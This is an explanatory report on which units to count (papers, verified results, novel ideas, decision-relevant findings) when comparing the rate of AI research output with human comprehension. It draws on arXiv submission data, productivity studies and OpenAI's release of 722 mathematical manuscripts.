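# What to count when comparing machine knowledge production with human understanding

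## What the comparison measures and which units are proposed

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now draft research papers, prove theorems, generate hypotheses and predict protein structures. Many researchers who study this output worry that machines produce knowledge faster than people can understand it. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) argues that the capacity to produce research can grow faster than the capacity to establish that its claims are sound. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) expect people to understand a falling share of correct findings if AI output outgrows their capacity to absorb it.

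The size of the difference between machine knowledge production and human understanding depends on what the analyst counts. A thousand machine-written papers may hold a few hundred correct results but only one or two findings that would lead anyone to act differently. Measures of human research already diverge in this way. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) describes at least five measures of research productivity and reports that they do not move together. Papers per researcher have risen sharply, AI-assisted work has gained a larger share of citations, and experiments on writing and coding show clear gains, but measures of novelty and breakthroughs have not kept pace.

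### A ratio of two flows

A precise version of the claim requires a ratio. This ratio, the gap, is machine production per year (P) divided by human comprehension per year (C), both measured in the same unit.

G = P / C

If machines produce 5,000 results in a year and people can comprehend 1,000, the gap is their ratio, 5. If the ratio is below 1, people have time to spare. The denominator, C, has to be what people could comprehend in the hours they have. People can't read more machine output than exists, so if C counted what they read, the ratio would never fall below 1.

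Communication researchers built a similar ratio before AI systems wrote papers. In *Tracking the Flow of Information into the Home*, Neuman, Park and Panek (2012) divided the minutes of media available each day to a typical American household by the minutes the household consumed. They converted print into minutes at a reading speed of 240 words a minute, so newspapers and radio could be measured on the same scale. The ratio rose from 82 in 1960 to 884 in 2005. Part of the rise came from extra radios in homes and cars, which increased the measured supply even when they received the same stations as the old ones. Raw counts usually have this weakness because they include duplicates, errors and already known material.

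The gap is different from the backlog, which is everything known to date minus everything that people understand to date. *On the impossibility of being expert* (Fraser, 2010) describes a newcomer to echocardiography, the imaging of the heart by ultrasound, who reads five papers an hour through every working day and so finishes 10,000 a year. Reading the existing literature would take 11 years and 124 days, during which other researchers would add at least 82,142 papers. That is about 7,200 new papers a year against a capacity of 10,000, or a gap of 0.72. The newcomer reads papers faster than researchers publish them, but would still need almost 41 years to catch up because the backlog is so large. If the gap instead stayed at 2 for a decade, the backlog would grow every year even though the gap did not change.

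Stocks are also harder to estimate because both lose content over time. *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era* (2026) points out that obsolete ideas, theories and technologies fall out of circulation. People also forget, retire and die. Estimating either stock therefore requires rates of both gain and loss, while estimating a flow requires only the count for one year.

### Four units and the tests they face

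The most familiar unit is the paper, such as a machine-drafted article on heart imaging. A verified result is a claim that has passed a stated check, such as expert review, replication or a formal proof. One example is a theorem proved in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A novel idea might be a proposed experiment that doesn't resemble any earlier proposal. A decision-relevant finding would change what a well-informed person chooses to do, as when a clinical trial leads doctors to stop prescribing a drug.

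Some developers prefer to describe machine output in researcher time. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman quotes Demis Hassabis, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, describing that achievement as "a billion years of PhD time done in one year". Such a figure estimates the labour people would have needed to do the work themselves. It does not measure how much anyone has to understand afterwards, so it cannot be the numerator of the gap.

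A usable unit should pass four tests. It has to apply to both machines and people, which rules out gigabytes of simulation data. Producers should not be able to inflate the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Items should add up, so that 100 from one source and 100 from another make 200. Finally, it has to be possible to count them with reasonable effort.

Splitting research into more papers is an old problem in the study of science. *Growth rates of modern science* (2014), a bibliometric analysis going back to the 1600s, lists the "least publishable unit", the smallest amount of work that will make a paper, among the main problems with counting publications. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) considered whether language models might lead mathematicians to break large theorems into small ones, but the average number of theorems and lemmas per paper was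 flat.

Brand's data also show the effect of counting items that do not add up. Among authors who had posted papers on the preprint server arXiv before 2020, the yearly number of papers bearing each author's name has risen steeply. When Brand divided the credit for each paper among its coauthors, the number was lower and nearly flat. Teams had grown, and the first method counts a paper with five authors five times.

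Papers are easy to count and can be used for both machines and people. Their counts can be added if the analyst enters each paper once, but the total rises when the same work is split into more papers. Counts are also inexact, and estimates of their growth differ widely. The Transmitter's *From bench to bot* quotes the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who put the growth in yearly publications between 1900 and 2015 at 500-fold. *Growth rates of modern science* (2020), a later work with the same main title as the bibliometric analysis, reports average growth of 4.10% a year, which compounds to only about a hundredfold over those 115 years.

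Verified results can be counted on both sides of the comparison and added up once duplicates are removed. Splitting one result into several can still inflate the count to some extent. Verification can take very little effort, as when a computer checks a formal proof, or many hours of an expert's time.

Novel ideas can be counted for both machines and humans, and a strict rule for judging similarity makes it hard to inflate the count by splitting one idea into several. But judging them takes a lot of work, and the counts can't simply be added together, because two lists of 100 distinct ideas may overlap. Milojević (2015) faced this problem in *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science*, when she counted distinct phrases in the titles of about 20 million articles as a proxy for concepts. Because a larger set of titles contains more distinct phrases regardless of its variety, she compared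 samples of equal size, each with 10,000 phrases from roughly 3,000 articles. She found that periods of conceptual growth did not necessarily coincide with growth in the number of publications. The similarity rule matters as much as the sample. In *Knowledge-Creating LLMs*, Cunningham (2026) speculates that a billion problems might reduce to about a dozen deep ones, in which case the number of distinct solutions depends almost entirely on how coarsely the analyst groups them.

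Decision-relevant findings can be counted for both machine knowledge production and human understanding. They are the hardest unit to split, since half a finding rarely changes a decision, but they take the most work to count. They are also difficult to add up, because two trials might each be enough to change the same prescription but together would change it only once. Counting them requires knowing what the decision-maker would otherwise have done, a problem studied in a branch of decision theory called value of information.

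### From raw count to useful findings

An analyst can get from one unit to another by filtering. The analyst starts with the raw count, keeps only the items that differ from one another, and then discards, in order, those that are incorrect, those already in the literature, and those that would not change anyone's decision. The yield of each step is the share of items that remains after it. Redundancy, the share of items that repeat another item in the same output or in the existing literature, lowers the yields for distinctness and newness.

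Medicine has working versions of this chain. McMaster PLUS, a literature service for clinicians, runs automated searches of about 125 journals each night, according to *The McMaster Health Information Research Unit*. Search filters pick out the relevant kinds of study, a machine-learning model selects those likely to be rigorous and clinically relevant, and research staff appraise the selected studies by hand. Clinical librarians call the inverse of an overall yield the "number needed to read", which *What do evidence-based secondary journals tell us* defines as the number of articles someone must read to find one high-quality and clinically relevant study or review. Yields can be very low. In *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (2025), a submission to two United States senators, Kapoor and Narayanan cite a review of more than 400 papers that used AI to diagnose COVID-19, none of which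 produced a clinically useful tool.

The following numbers are invented. An AI system produces 10,000 manuscripts in a year, each with one main claim, and the people in the field have 6,000 hours a year to spend on them. Reading a manuscript takes 3 hours and understanding it takes 20, so people can read 2,000 manuscripts a year or understand 300.

| Items counted | Yield of the step | Items left | Gap if people read | Gap if people understand |
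|---|---|---|---|---|
| All manuscripts | – | 10,000 | 5 | 33 |
| Distinct | 40% | 4,000 | 2 | 13 |
| Also correct | 50% | 2,000 | 1 | 6.7 |
| Also new | 30% | 600 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Also useful | 10% | 60 | 0.03 | 0.2 |

The yields multiply to 0.6%, so the number needed to read is 167. The gap at the bottom of the reading column is more than a thousand times smaller than the gap at the top right of the table, although the machine, the people and the year are the same. Any single figure therefore depends on which row and column are chosen.

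The last two columns are there because the human side needs the same conversion as the machine side. Dividing 60 useful findings by 2,000 manuscripts read, to get 0.03, treats a finding and a manuscript as equal. The table can do this because it assumes that each surviving item is still one manuscript and still takes 3 hours to read. In a real case, the analyst has to measure the hours again for each unit. Hours alone may not be enough. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) stresses that evaluating an AI contribution can require more expertise, as well as more time, than is available, and an extra thousand hours from people without the relevant training adds little to C.

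The table also assumes that filtering takes none of the readers' time. Suppose instead that people read 2,000 of the 10,000 manuscripts at random, with no filtering beforehand. At a yield of 0.6%, they come across 12 of the 60 useful findings. The gap in useful findings is then 60/12 = 5, the same as the gap in raw manuscripts. A low yield narrows the gap only if something removes the failing items before people read them. The machine-learning model at McMaster does some of this filtering. It keeps 99% of the articles that meet the criteria and reduces manual appraisal work by 60%.

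### The size of the gap and its growth

A gap can be small and growing fast, or large and stable. If production grows by a rate p each year, human comprehension by c and the yield by y (negative when the yield falls), the gap grows each year by

(1 + p)(1 + y) / (1 + c) − 1

When the yield is constant, y is zero and drops out. The media figures provide a check. Neuman and colleagues took their method from the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, who had found that the supply of words in the United States grew by 8.8% a year and consumption by 3.3%. At those rates, the ratio of supply to consumption grows by 5.3% a year, and the rise from 82 to 884 between 1960 and 2005 works out at 5.4% a year. If only one available minute in a hundred was worth anyone's attention in both years, and people could find those minutes, the ratios fall to 0.82 and 8.84, but the second is still almost eleven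 times the first.

A constant yield does change when the gap reaches a given size. If production grows by 50% a year and comprehension by 2% (again, invented rates), the gap grows by 47% a year in any unit with a constant yield. At the 0.6% yield in the table, the gap in useful findings takes about thirteen years to reach today's gap in manuscripts.

A falling yield slows the growth of the gap. If the yield drops by 20% each year, the gap grows by 18% instead of 47%, and if it drops by a third each year, the gap shrinks by about 2%. Yields can fall because a system repeats itself more as it produces more, or because each further unit of research effort adds less than the one before. Even an accurate measurement of one year's yield therefore cannot settle whether people are falling further behind.

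### One reader or many

The measure of human understanding also depends on whose comprehension the analyst counts. It can be individual comprehension, which is what one given person understands, or collective comprehension, which is what at least one living person understands.

Alarming figures usually concern individuals. *The Third Cognitive Revolution* estimates that if two hours of reading a week kept a biomedical scientist up to date in 1955, a similar scientist in 2016 would have needed between 308 and 638 hours a week, more than the 168 hours a week contains. The estimate holds the breadth of the field fixed and treats every paper as worth reading. Scientists have responded by narrowing their specialities, and *The Affective Science Network* reports that some laboratories divide the journals among their members.

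By Fraser's figures, a specialist in cardiac imaging who reads one paper every working day, or 250 a year, reads 1 in 8.9 of the field's new papers, so the individual gap is 8.9. If twenty such specialists choose their papers at random and independently, together they read about 91% of the year's papers, and the group's gap is 1.1. Nine specialists who divided the list among themselves could cover all of it. These gaps are in papers read. Understanding the papers would take longer, but the difference between one reader and twenty would remain.

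Heidari and Mohseni use a more demanding idea of collective understanding. Several people may each grasp only part of a finding, but the community as a whole must be able to check and contest it and must pass that ability on to new members. A result that only one elderly expert understands, and has taught to nobody, counts as collective comprehension under the rule that at least one living person must understand it, but it falls short of their standard. A long proof in ten parts, each grasped by a different specialist, can meet their standard. Under the simpler rule, an analyst who counts the parts records ten understood results, and one who counts the whole theorem records none.

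## Papers: the rise in AI-assisted publications

*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that the preprint server arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024. In September 2026 it received 40,363, so monthly submissions nearly doubled in two years, after taking eight years to double before that.

The timing suggests that language models are responsible, but submission counts do not record who used them. To find out, researchers have either followed individual authors or looked for sudden changes in the totals.

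### Output per researcher

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues tracked authors across 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 (*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, 2025). About 1.2 million were on arXiv, 221,000 on bioRxiv (life sciences) and 676,000 on SSRN (social sciences and law). They excluded the core fields of AI research so that rapid growth there would not be mistaken for a gain in productivity. To detect AI-assisted writing, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, compared word frequencies in the originals and the rewrites, and flagged later abstracts that resembled the rewrites. They counted an author as an adopter from the first flagged paper onwards. Adopters' output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN, relative to similar authors without a flagged paper.

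The estimates ranged from 23.7% for arXiv authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries to 89.3% for bioRxiv authors with Asian names at Asian institutions. Kusumegi and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of writing in a second language, which a language model reduces.

The rule for dating adoption could produce such a rise by itself. A month in which an author posts five papers offers five chances of a flag, and a month with one paper offers only one. The month just before the first flag, by definition, contains no flagged paper, so it tends to be a month with few papers. Later months then look productive by comparison. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, calculated the size of this illusion. Suppose an author posts papers at random, averaging μ a month, and the detector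 flags each one with probability p. Average output is then

μ(1 − p) in the month before the first flag, and μ in the months after the flagged one.

Output appears to rise by a factor of 1/(1 − p). If p is 0.3, that is a rise of 43%, although the author has changed nothing.

Renault and colleagues then repeated the original analysis on arXiv data with flags that carried no information about language models. Flagging abstracts that contained the words "data", "paper" or "find" produced an average rise of about 45%, compared with 43% for their version of the real detector. Random flags produced a rise of about 35%. When they ran the real detector on the period from January 2020 to June 2022, before ChatGPT existed, output appeared to rise by about 12%. They do not claim that language models leave output unchanged, but because the design produces a rise in all of these cases, we cannot use it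 to determine how much of the 36.2% is real. Kusumegi and colleagues had cautioned that they did not establish causation and that the date of adoption might depend on productivity.

*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* cites another estimate, also based on inferring adoption from wording, that adopters were 15% more productive in 2023 and 36% more productive in 2024. Adopters may also differ from other authors. In 1.1 million papers from 2020 to 2024, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) found more signs of machine-modified text in shorter papers, in crowded research areas and in papers whose first authors often post preprints. Someone who writes many short papers in a crowded field would probably publish more than their colleagues even without a language model.

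### Three times as many papers

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger difference. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A text classifier, checked against expert labels, identified 310,957 papers (0.75%) that used AI methods. Researchers who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations.

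Most of this research predates language models that could draft a paper. Scientists commonly used statistical classifiers and neural networks to analyse images and other data. The figure of 3.02 therefore mainly reflects the use of AI as a research instrument and does not measure the effect of automated writing.

Some of the difference could arise because scientists who publish more are more likely to be classed as AI scientists. In their analysis of careers, Hao and colleagues put scientists in this group if they have published any AI-augmented paper. If 0.75% of papers used AI at random, a researcher with 10 papers would have a 7% chance of being included, and one with 100 papers would have a 53% chance. Well-funded laboratories may also adopt new methods earlier and publish more for other reasons. The difference persisted when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers,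 so selection is unlikely to explain all of it, but they say they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

Their other headline figure is a 4.63% contraction in the range of topics. To measure range, they represented each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar topics lie close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from the same field, found the centre of each batch, and measured the distance from the centre to the farthest paper. After 1,000 draws in each field, the median distance was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. The method builds on the equal-sized samples that Milojević used to count distinct phrases in titles.

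Equal samples make the comparison fair, but they also limit what it can show. A batch of 1,000 AI papers covers 4.63% less ground than a batch of 1,000 others. The range of topics in science as a whole has not necessarily shrunk by that amount, because publishing an extra AI paper does not remove any topic that other people study. Multiplying 3.02 papers by 0.95 does not give topics per researcher either, because coverage is measured as a distance, and distances do not add up the way counts do. The narrowing seems fairly robust. It appeared in more than 70% of over 200 subfields, and AI papers were more common in areas with plentiful data. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which makes it easier for groups to repeat each other's work without noticing.

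### The surge on arXiv in 2026

Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, fitted growth trends to arXiv's monthly totals and looked for breaks, without trying to detect machine-written text. Between January 2022 and November 2025, the number of papers without a computer science listing grew by 8.1% a year, close to the archive's long-run rate of about 9%, while the number of computer science papers grew by 24%. Three years of widespread chatbot use had no visible effect on the number of papers in other fields.

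Whether this result conflicts with a 36% rise among adopters depends on how many authors adopted AI. If one in ten did, total output would have risen by less than 4%, which is smaller than the ordinary monthly scatter around arXiv's trend.

Between December 2025 and February 2026, growth in the number of papers outside computer science suddenly accelerated. This happened shortly after companies released models that could carry out long research tasks with little supervision. From December to September, the number of papers without a computer science listing was 17% above its earlier trend, and the number of mathematics papers was 27% above its own.

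METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, tracks submissions by branch of mathematics in *How much has discovery accelerated?*. Submissions in combinatorics, which studies finite structures such as networks and arrangements, rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. January was not unusually low, since the monthly average for 2025 was 368. METR warns that the series "clearly cannot be taken as an index of discoveries", but considers it a useful starting point.

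Contaldi argues that the increase is largest in fields where researchers can complete a project at a desk. In theoretical particle physics, year-on-year growth in submissions for the first nine months rose from 4.3% in 2025 to 21.6% in 2026, while in experimental particle physics it fell from 13.8% to 10.6%. Within mathematics, submissions in differential geometry nearly tripled between September 2025 and September 2026, while those in numerical analysis and optimisation rose by a factor of 1.6. This pattern is consistent with an effect of AI, but submission records do not show which papers involved it, and Contaldi notes that an unrelated change in the more formal fields could have produced a similar pattern.

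Accounts also differ on who is writing the extra papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told The Insider that a relatively small share of authors submit many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. Contaldi found a broader increase in mathematics. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the number of mathematics papers not also listed under computer science rose from 3,945 to 8,203, and the number of distinct authors rose from 8,267 to 13,536. On a logarithmic scale, the larger number of authors accounts for 67% of the growth, higher output per author for 18% and smaller teams for 15%. Both accounts can be true, because a few people can take up much of the moderators' time without writing most of the additional papers.

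From 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4% more than in September, which had the same number of weekdays. Such a rise would be expected if most of the growth came from people who submit one or two papers. Coauthors can also easily avoid the cap by taking turns uploading, since it applies only to the person who uploads a paper.

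Growth in the number of authors also affects the gap. Mathematics papers rose by 108% in a year, but papers per active author rose by only 27%. The 27% figure would be the better guide to the extra burden on readers if every new author were also a new reader, but many of them were probably reading mathematics before they appeared in the September data.

Totals can also hide a change in how people work. In quantitative biology, submissions fell by 3.4% between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, but single-author papers rose by 44%. For Contaldi's own paper, an extreme case, an AI agent retrieved the data, ran the statistics and wrote the first draft, finishing about 3.75 hours after his first question. He estimates that the same work would otherwise have taken at least a working week.

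### Papers made from templates

Some research designs let researchers produce papers almost without limit. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) is a public database with hundreds of measurements of Americans' health, diet and habits. Suchak and colleagues (2025) documented a surge of formulaic papers that each used NHANES data to link one predictor to one health condition. Researchers can produce another paper by changing the predictor or the condition. Many of the papers ignored other causes of the condition, used only some of the available years without a clear reason, or did not correct for the number of associations that other researchers had tested.

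Suppose a database contains 50 predictors and 40 diseases. Testing each predictor against each disease would give 2,000 possible papers. If no predictor were connected with any disease, and authors used the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about 100 of the tests would still be significant. If authors published only those results, they would add about 100 papers, none with a correct finding.

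In a more deliberate demonstration from finance, Robert Novy-Marx and Mihail Velikov searched accounting data for signals that predict stock returns, then had language models write several complete papers about each signal that passed their tests. The versions gave different theoretical explanations for the same statistical pattern. By design, the number of papers was several times the number of empirical findings, and asking for another version would have raised it further. The papers do not test which explanation is right, though an analyst might count each one as a separate idea.

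Some AI systems choose and run experiments as well as write them up. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Science or Slop?*, paired each of 390 AI-generated papers with a human-written paper of the same type on a similar problem. They measured six faults in how a paper's parts fit together, such as key claims with nothing leading up to them, or tables of results without a concrete example. These measures identified the AI paper in 85.9% of pairs, compared with 68.7% for the best detector based on wording. However, the human papers had all passed review at leading venues and the AI papers had not gone through the same filter, so selection may explain part of the difference. The same faults also help to separate rejected from accepted papers at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in every year from 2017 to 2025, so people were producing them before language models could write a paper.

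Readers used to be able to treat complex writing as a rough sign that a paper was free of such faults. Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a journal or conference among preprints without signs of machine help, but a lower chance among those with such signs. An editor who trusted polished prose would now let weaker papers through, and would have to spend longer on each paper to maintain the same standard.

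### What one paper contains

Researchers were splitting their work into more papers long before ChatGPT, so human papers were not a stable unit even before the surge, which makes the surge harder to interpret. When a team reports one survey in three papers, anyone who wants all the findings has to read three introductions and three descriptions of the same method. According to The Insider, arXiv's moderators increasingly see narrow papers with little content and single studies artificially split into several.

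Papers also vary in conceptual content. Milojević's counts of title phrases imply that a thousand papers from one decade may contain fewer concepts than a thousand from another. These counts are only approximate, because authors can rename an old idea or pursue a new one under a familiar name.

Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *More of the same?*, looked for repetition in the full text of more than 26,000 papers from eight fields. For each field and each year from 2015 to 2025, they compared 300 papers with 3,000 from the previous five years. They cut the texts into overlapping passages and used a language model to find pairs with closely related content. They required pairs to share a minimum number of technical terms, and excluded those with a shared author or a directly copied phrase of five words or more. Because the comparison sample stayed the same size, growth in the literature alone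 could not produce more matches.

The share of text that resembled recent work roughly tripled, from an average of 0.43% between 2015 and 2020 to 1.34% in 2025. By then, a quarter of papers contained at least one matching passage. Only about 5% of the matched pairs had a citation between them, which suggests that few authors were building openly on the earlier work. In a replication using Europe PMC, a separate database of life science papers, the share rose proportionally less, from 1.56% to 2.97%.

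These figures do not measure how often papers repeat findings, since two papers may describe the same background in similar terms and then report different results. To compare ideas more directly, Doron-Arad and Mossel had a language model judge whether matched passages made essentially the same scientific claim. It found 139 such pairs in 2025, more than five times the yearly average for 2015 to 2020. The 2025 sample contained 2,400 papers, so at most about 6% of them made a claim that the method could match. A search of the whole literature would find more repetition than a search of 3,000 papers, but one repeated claim does not make an entire paper redundant.

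Language models are also unlikely to have started the trend, because the best estimate for its beginning is 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. Doron-Arad and Mossel suggest that the models have accelerated the convergence, perhaps because they tend to produce the most common phrasing in their training papers. Their study does not test this explanation.

### Rescher's fractional power

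If a growing literature contains more routine and repeated work, important findings should grow more slowly than papers. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed a formula for this in *Scientific Progress* (1978). If T is the total number of findings, the number that reach a given standard of importance is

I = T^λ

where λ lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller for higher standards. For findings of the very first rank, he proposed that the number grows only with the logarithm of T. When the literature grows at a constant percentage rate, first-rate discoveries then arrive at a constant number per year.

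Suppose that total findings grow in proportion to papers, and that papers increase a hundredfold. That is roughly how much yearly output would have grown between 1900 and 2015 at the 4.1% annual rate given earlier.

| Exponent λ | Rise in important findings | Important share of all findings, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100-fold | 100% |
| 3/4 | 32-fold | 32% |
| 1/2 | 10-fold | 10% |
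| 1/4 | 3.2-fold | 3.2% |

If the number of important findings grows as the square root of the number of papers, a hundredfold increase in papers would give people ten times as many important findings to understand, and a hundred times as many papers to search through to find them. The gap between machine production and human understanding would therefore grow much less when measured in important findings than when measured in papers.

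The evidence for any particular exponent is weak, partly because the definition of importance can determine the answer. Defining important papers as the most cited 1% sets the exponent at 1, because that 1% grows in proportion to the total. Counting Nobel Prizes gives an exponent close to zero, because the committees award about the same number each year. A proper test would need a standard of importance that stays the same as the literature grows. Castellacci and colleagues review evidence that breakthroughs have grown more slowly than publications, which is consistent with an exponent below 1 but does not establish its value.

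The formula also works better for steady growth than for a sudden surge. If yearly mathematics output doubles, applying an exponent of a half to the yearly figures gives a 41% rise in important results. Applying it to all the mathematics written to date gives nearly twice as many important results that year, because one unusual year hardly changes the total. Rescher was also describing research by people. Template papers could lower the exponent, because they make routine findings easier to produce but not difficult ones, while a system that proved major theorems could raise it. It will take years to judge which papers from 2026 were important.

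### The case for counting papers

Papers are easy to count for both machines and people, and they have a long record. arXiv's monthly totals go back to 1991, and Contaldi's agent could retrieve and analyse them in an afternoon. A sudden break in the series is useful evidence that something has changed, even when the cause is uncertain.

The strongest objection to counting papers is that it changes what authors publish. Vincent Larivière, who studies scholarly publishing, argues that treating publication counts as productivity has drawn researchers towards small problems that are sure to yield something publishable. "Of course we need more science," he says in *AI research papers are getting better, and it’s a big problem* (Dzieza, 2026), "but do we need more papers?" AI makes it easier to meet a target that was already a poor guide to knowledge. Contaldi goes further, considering publication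 counts from after late 2025 no longer comparable with earlier ones in the fields where the surge occurred, which removes much of the advantage of a long series when people most want to use it.

Paper counts measure the work of screening much better than they measure new knowledge. arXiv's 40,363 submissions in September 2026 generated almost 9,000 support tickets for its staff and moderators. A moderator has to open every submission to learn whether it contains a new theorem, one part of a survey split into three papers, or a reworded copy of last year's result.

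## Verified results: OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts

Verified results are a stricter unit than papers, and mathematics suits them well because computers can check formal proofs. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results from an unreleased model on GitHub, a site for sharing code. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took roughly as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a premium version of the company's chatbot.

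### Counting the October release

OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and released the results it judged significant enough to publish, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The results filled 722 manuscripts, which OpenAI sorted into 372 families of related results. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day later because of a sign error. The error invalidated a central argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting claims and stating assumptions more clearly.

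After three withdrawals, 719 of the 722 manuscripts remained. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a formal proof in Lean. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (29 November 2026) gives the same share and the same three withdrawals. It adds that other manuscripts had needed corrections for errors that invalidated their conclusions, so more manuscripts were wrong than the three that were withdrawn.

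If each family has one main result, 42% comes to about 156 formally proved results. One could also count only famous problems. In *New Math from OpenAI*, Zvi (2026) cites a tally by Proof of Atlas in which the release covers 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics.

| Unit | Number | What would change the number |
|---|---|---|
| Problems posed | about 4,000 | Asking more questions |
| Manuscripts published | 722 | Splitting or merging the write-ups |
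| Manuscripts left after withdrawals | 719 | Finding more errors |
| Result families | 372 | Grouping the results more or less broadly |
| Main results with a formal proof | about 156 | Formalising more of the proofs |
| "Top 500" open problems | 90 | Ranking the problems differently |

News reports treated the release's 372 families of manuscripts as 372 problems. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* describes solutions and progress on 372 major problems, and Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* makes the same conversion in its title. But a family is a group of manuscripts and need not match one problem. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026), an index to part of the release, lists one family that covers two named conjectures. Another family gives a faster method for Subset Sum, the problem of choosing numbers from a list so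 that they add up to a target. The faster method is progress on a problem that will remain open to further improvement.

Dividing the 372 families by the 4,000 problems suggests that the model solved about 9% of them. This is a rough estimate, because OpenAI chose what to publish and the families do not correspond exactly to problems. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to also publish the problems that the model failed to solve. Including the failures also raises the computing time per family. If each failed attempt used as much computing as the average success, the 4,000 attempts took 12,000 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, or about 32 hours per family instead of three.

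The count of 4,000 problems may not be an independent measure either, because the model may have written some of them, and its operators could have it write as many as they like. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that they doubted anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. They suspected that the model had posed these problems itself. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this.

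### How many of the results are correct

The 0.4% error rate implied by three withdrawals out of 722 is misleading. It includes only the errors that people had found within a day, and it counts one sign error three times because two of the manuscripts depended on the third. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn papers, that he was not surprised to see an error spread across several manuscripts. Analysts usually treat the items in a count as separate, but when results build on each other, one failure can remove a whole group.

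Zvi notes that the withdrawn group had no Lean proofs. Sutherland is concerned about the results that still lack them, which make up more than half of the total. He expects most to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors that may be serious. If 5% of the 216 or so main results without a formal proof were wrong, the release would contain about eleven false results that nobody had yet identified.

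Fakti reports that an OpenAI representative told Retraction Watch that about 50% of the results had been released without full verification, but 42% with a formal proof leaves 58% without one. OpenAI may have fully verified some results by other means, or the two percentages may refer to different units. Reports also conflict on outside confirmation. Engadget states that an independent advisory group of mathematicians had confirmed the breakthroughs. According to International Business Times, the group had not endorsed the findings, although it said that the release included solutions to "hundreds" of open questions. A cautious count of verified results would therefore include only those with a formal proof, and even these need a further check.

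### What a family contains

A family of manuscripts can include a principal result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average family has 1.9 manuscripts, but the number varies by subject. Fortnow lists 50 papers in 37 families for combinatorics. A mixed selection from logic, quantum computing, probability and other areas has more papers (65) but fewer families (26).

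Consequences are the easiest of these to overcount. Some follow from the principal result in a line or two, and a reader who has understood that result can absorb them in minutes. Others need a long argument. Giving every consequence the same weight as the principal result exaggerates how much people have to learn, but excluding them all leaves out substantial work.

Alternative proofs are harder to classify. A second proof of a theorem adds nothing to a count of established facts, but mathematicians still value new proofs of old theorems. In 1896, Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin proved the prime number theorem, which describes how prime numbers thin out. Their proofs relied on the calculus of complex numbers. Half a century later, Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős found a proof that did not use it, which many mathematicians had thought impossible. The theorem was already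 established, but their work added knowledge of how to prove it by elementary means.

A second proof can also make people more confident in a theorem. If two proofs each had a 10% chance of a fatal error, and the errors were independent, the chance that both failed would be 1%. Two proofs from the same model are less reassuring, because the model may make the same mistake in both.

It therefore helps to count theorems and proofs separately. Suppose a family has three proofs of one theorem, and a mathematician studies one of them. She has a reason to believe everything the family establishes, but she has understood only a third of its arguments. The ratio of what was produced to what she has understood is 1 for theorems and 3 for proofs. Which ratio matters depends on whether she wants to use the theorem or learn the methods.

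### How Lean checks a proof

To formalise a theorem, a person or an AI system first writes its statement in Lean, using definitions from a shared library or adding new ones, and then writes the proof as a series of instructions, such as "argue by induction" or "apply this earlier theorem". Lean expands the instructions into elementary steps. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions, the rules of logic and a short list of axioms, and rejects the proof if any step fails.

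In Lean, an author can skip part of a proof by typing "sorry". Lean accepts the file with a warning, which lets people work on the rest of the argument first. Reviewers therefore search for "sorry" before they trust a proof. They also have Lean list the axioms the proof uses, because an author could add the desired conclusion as an axiom and "prove" it in one step.

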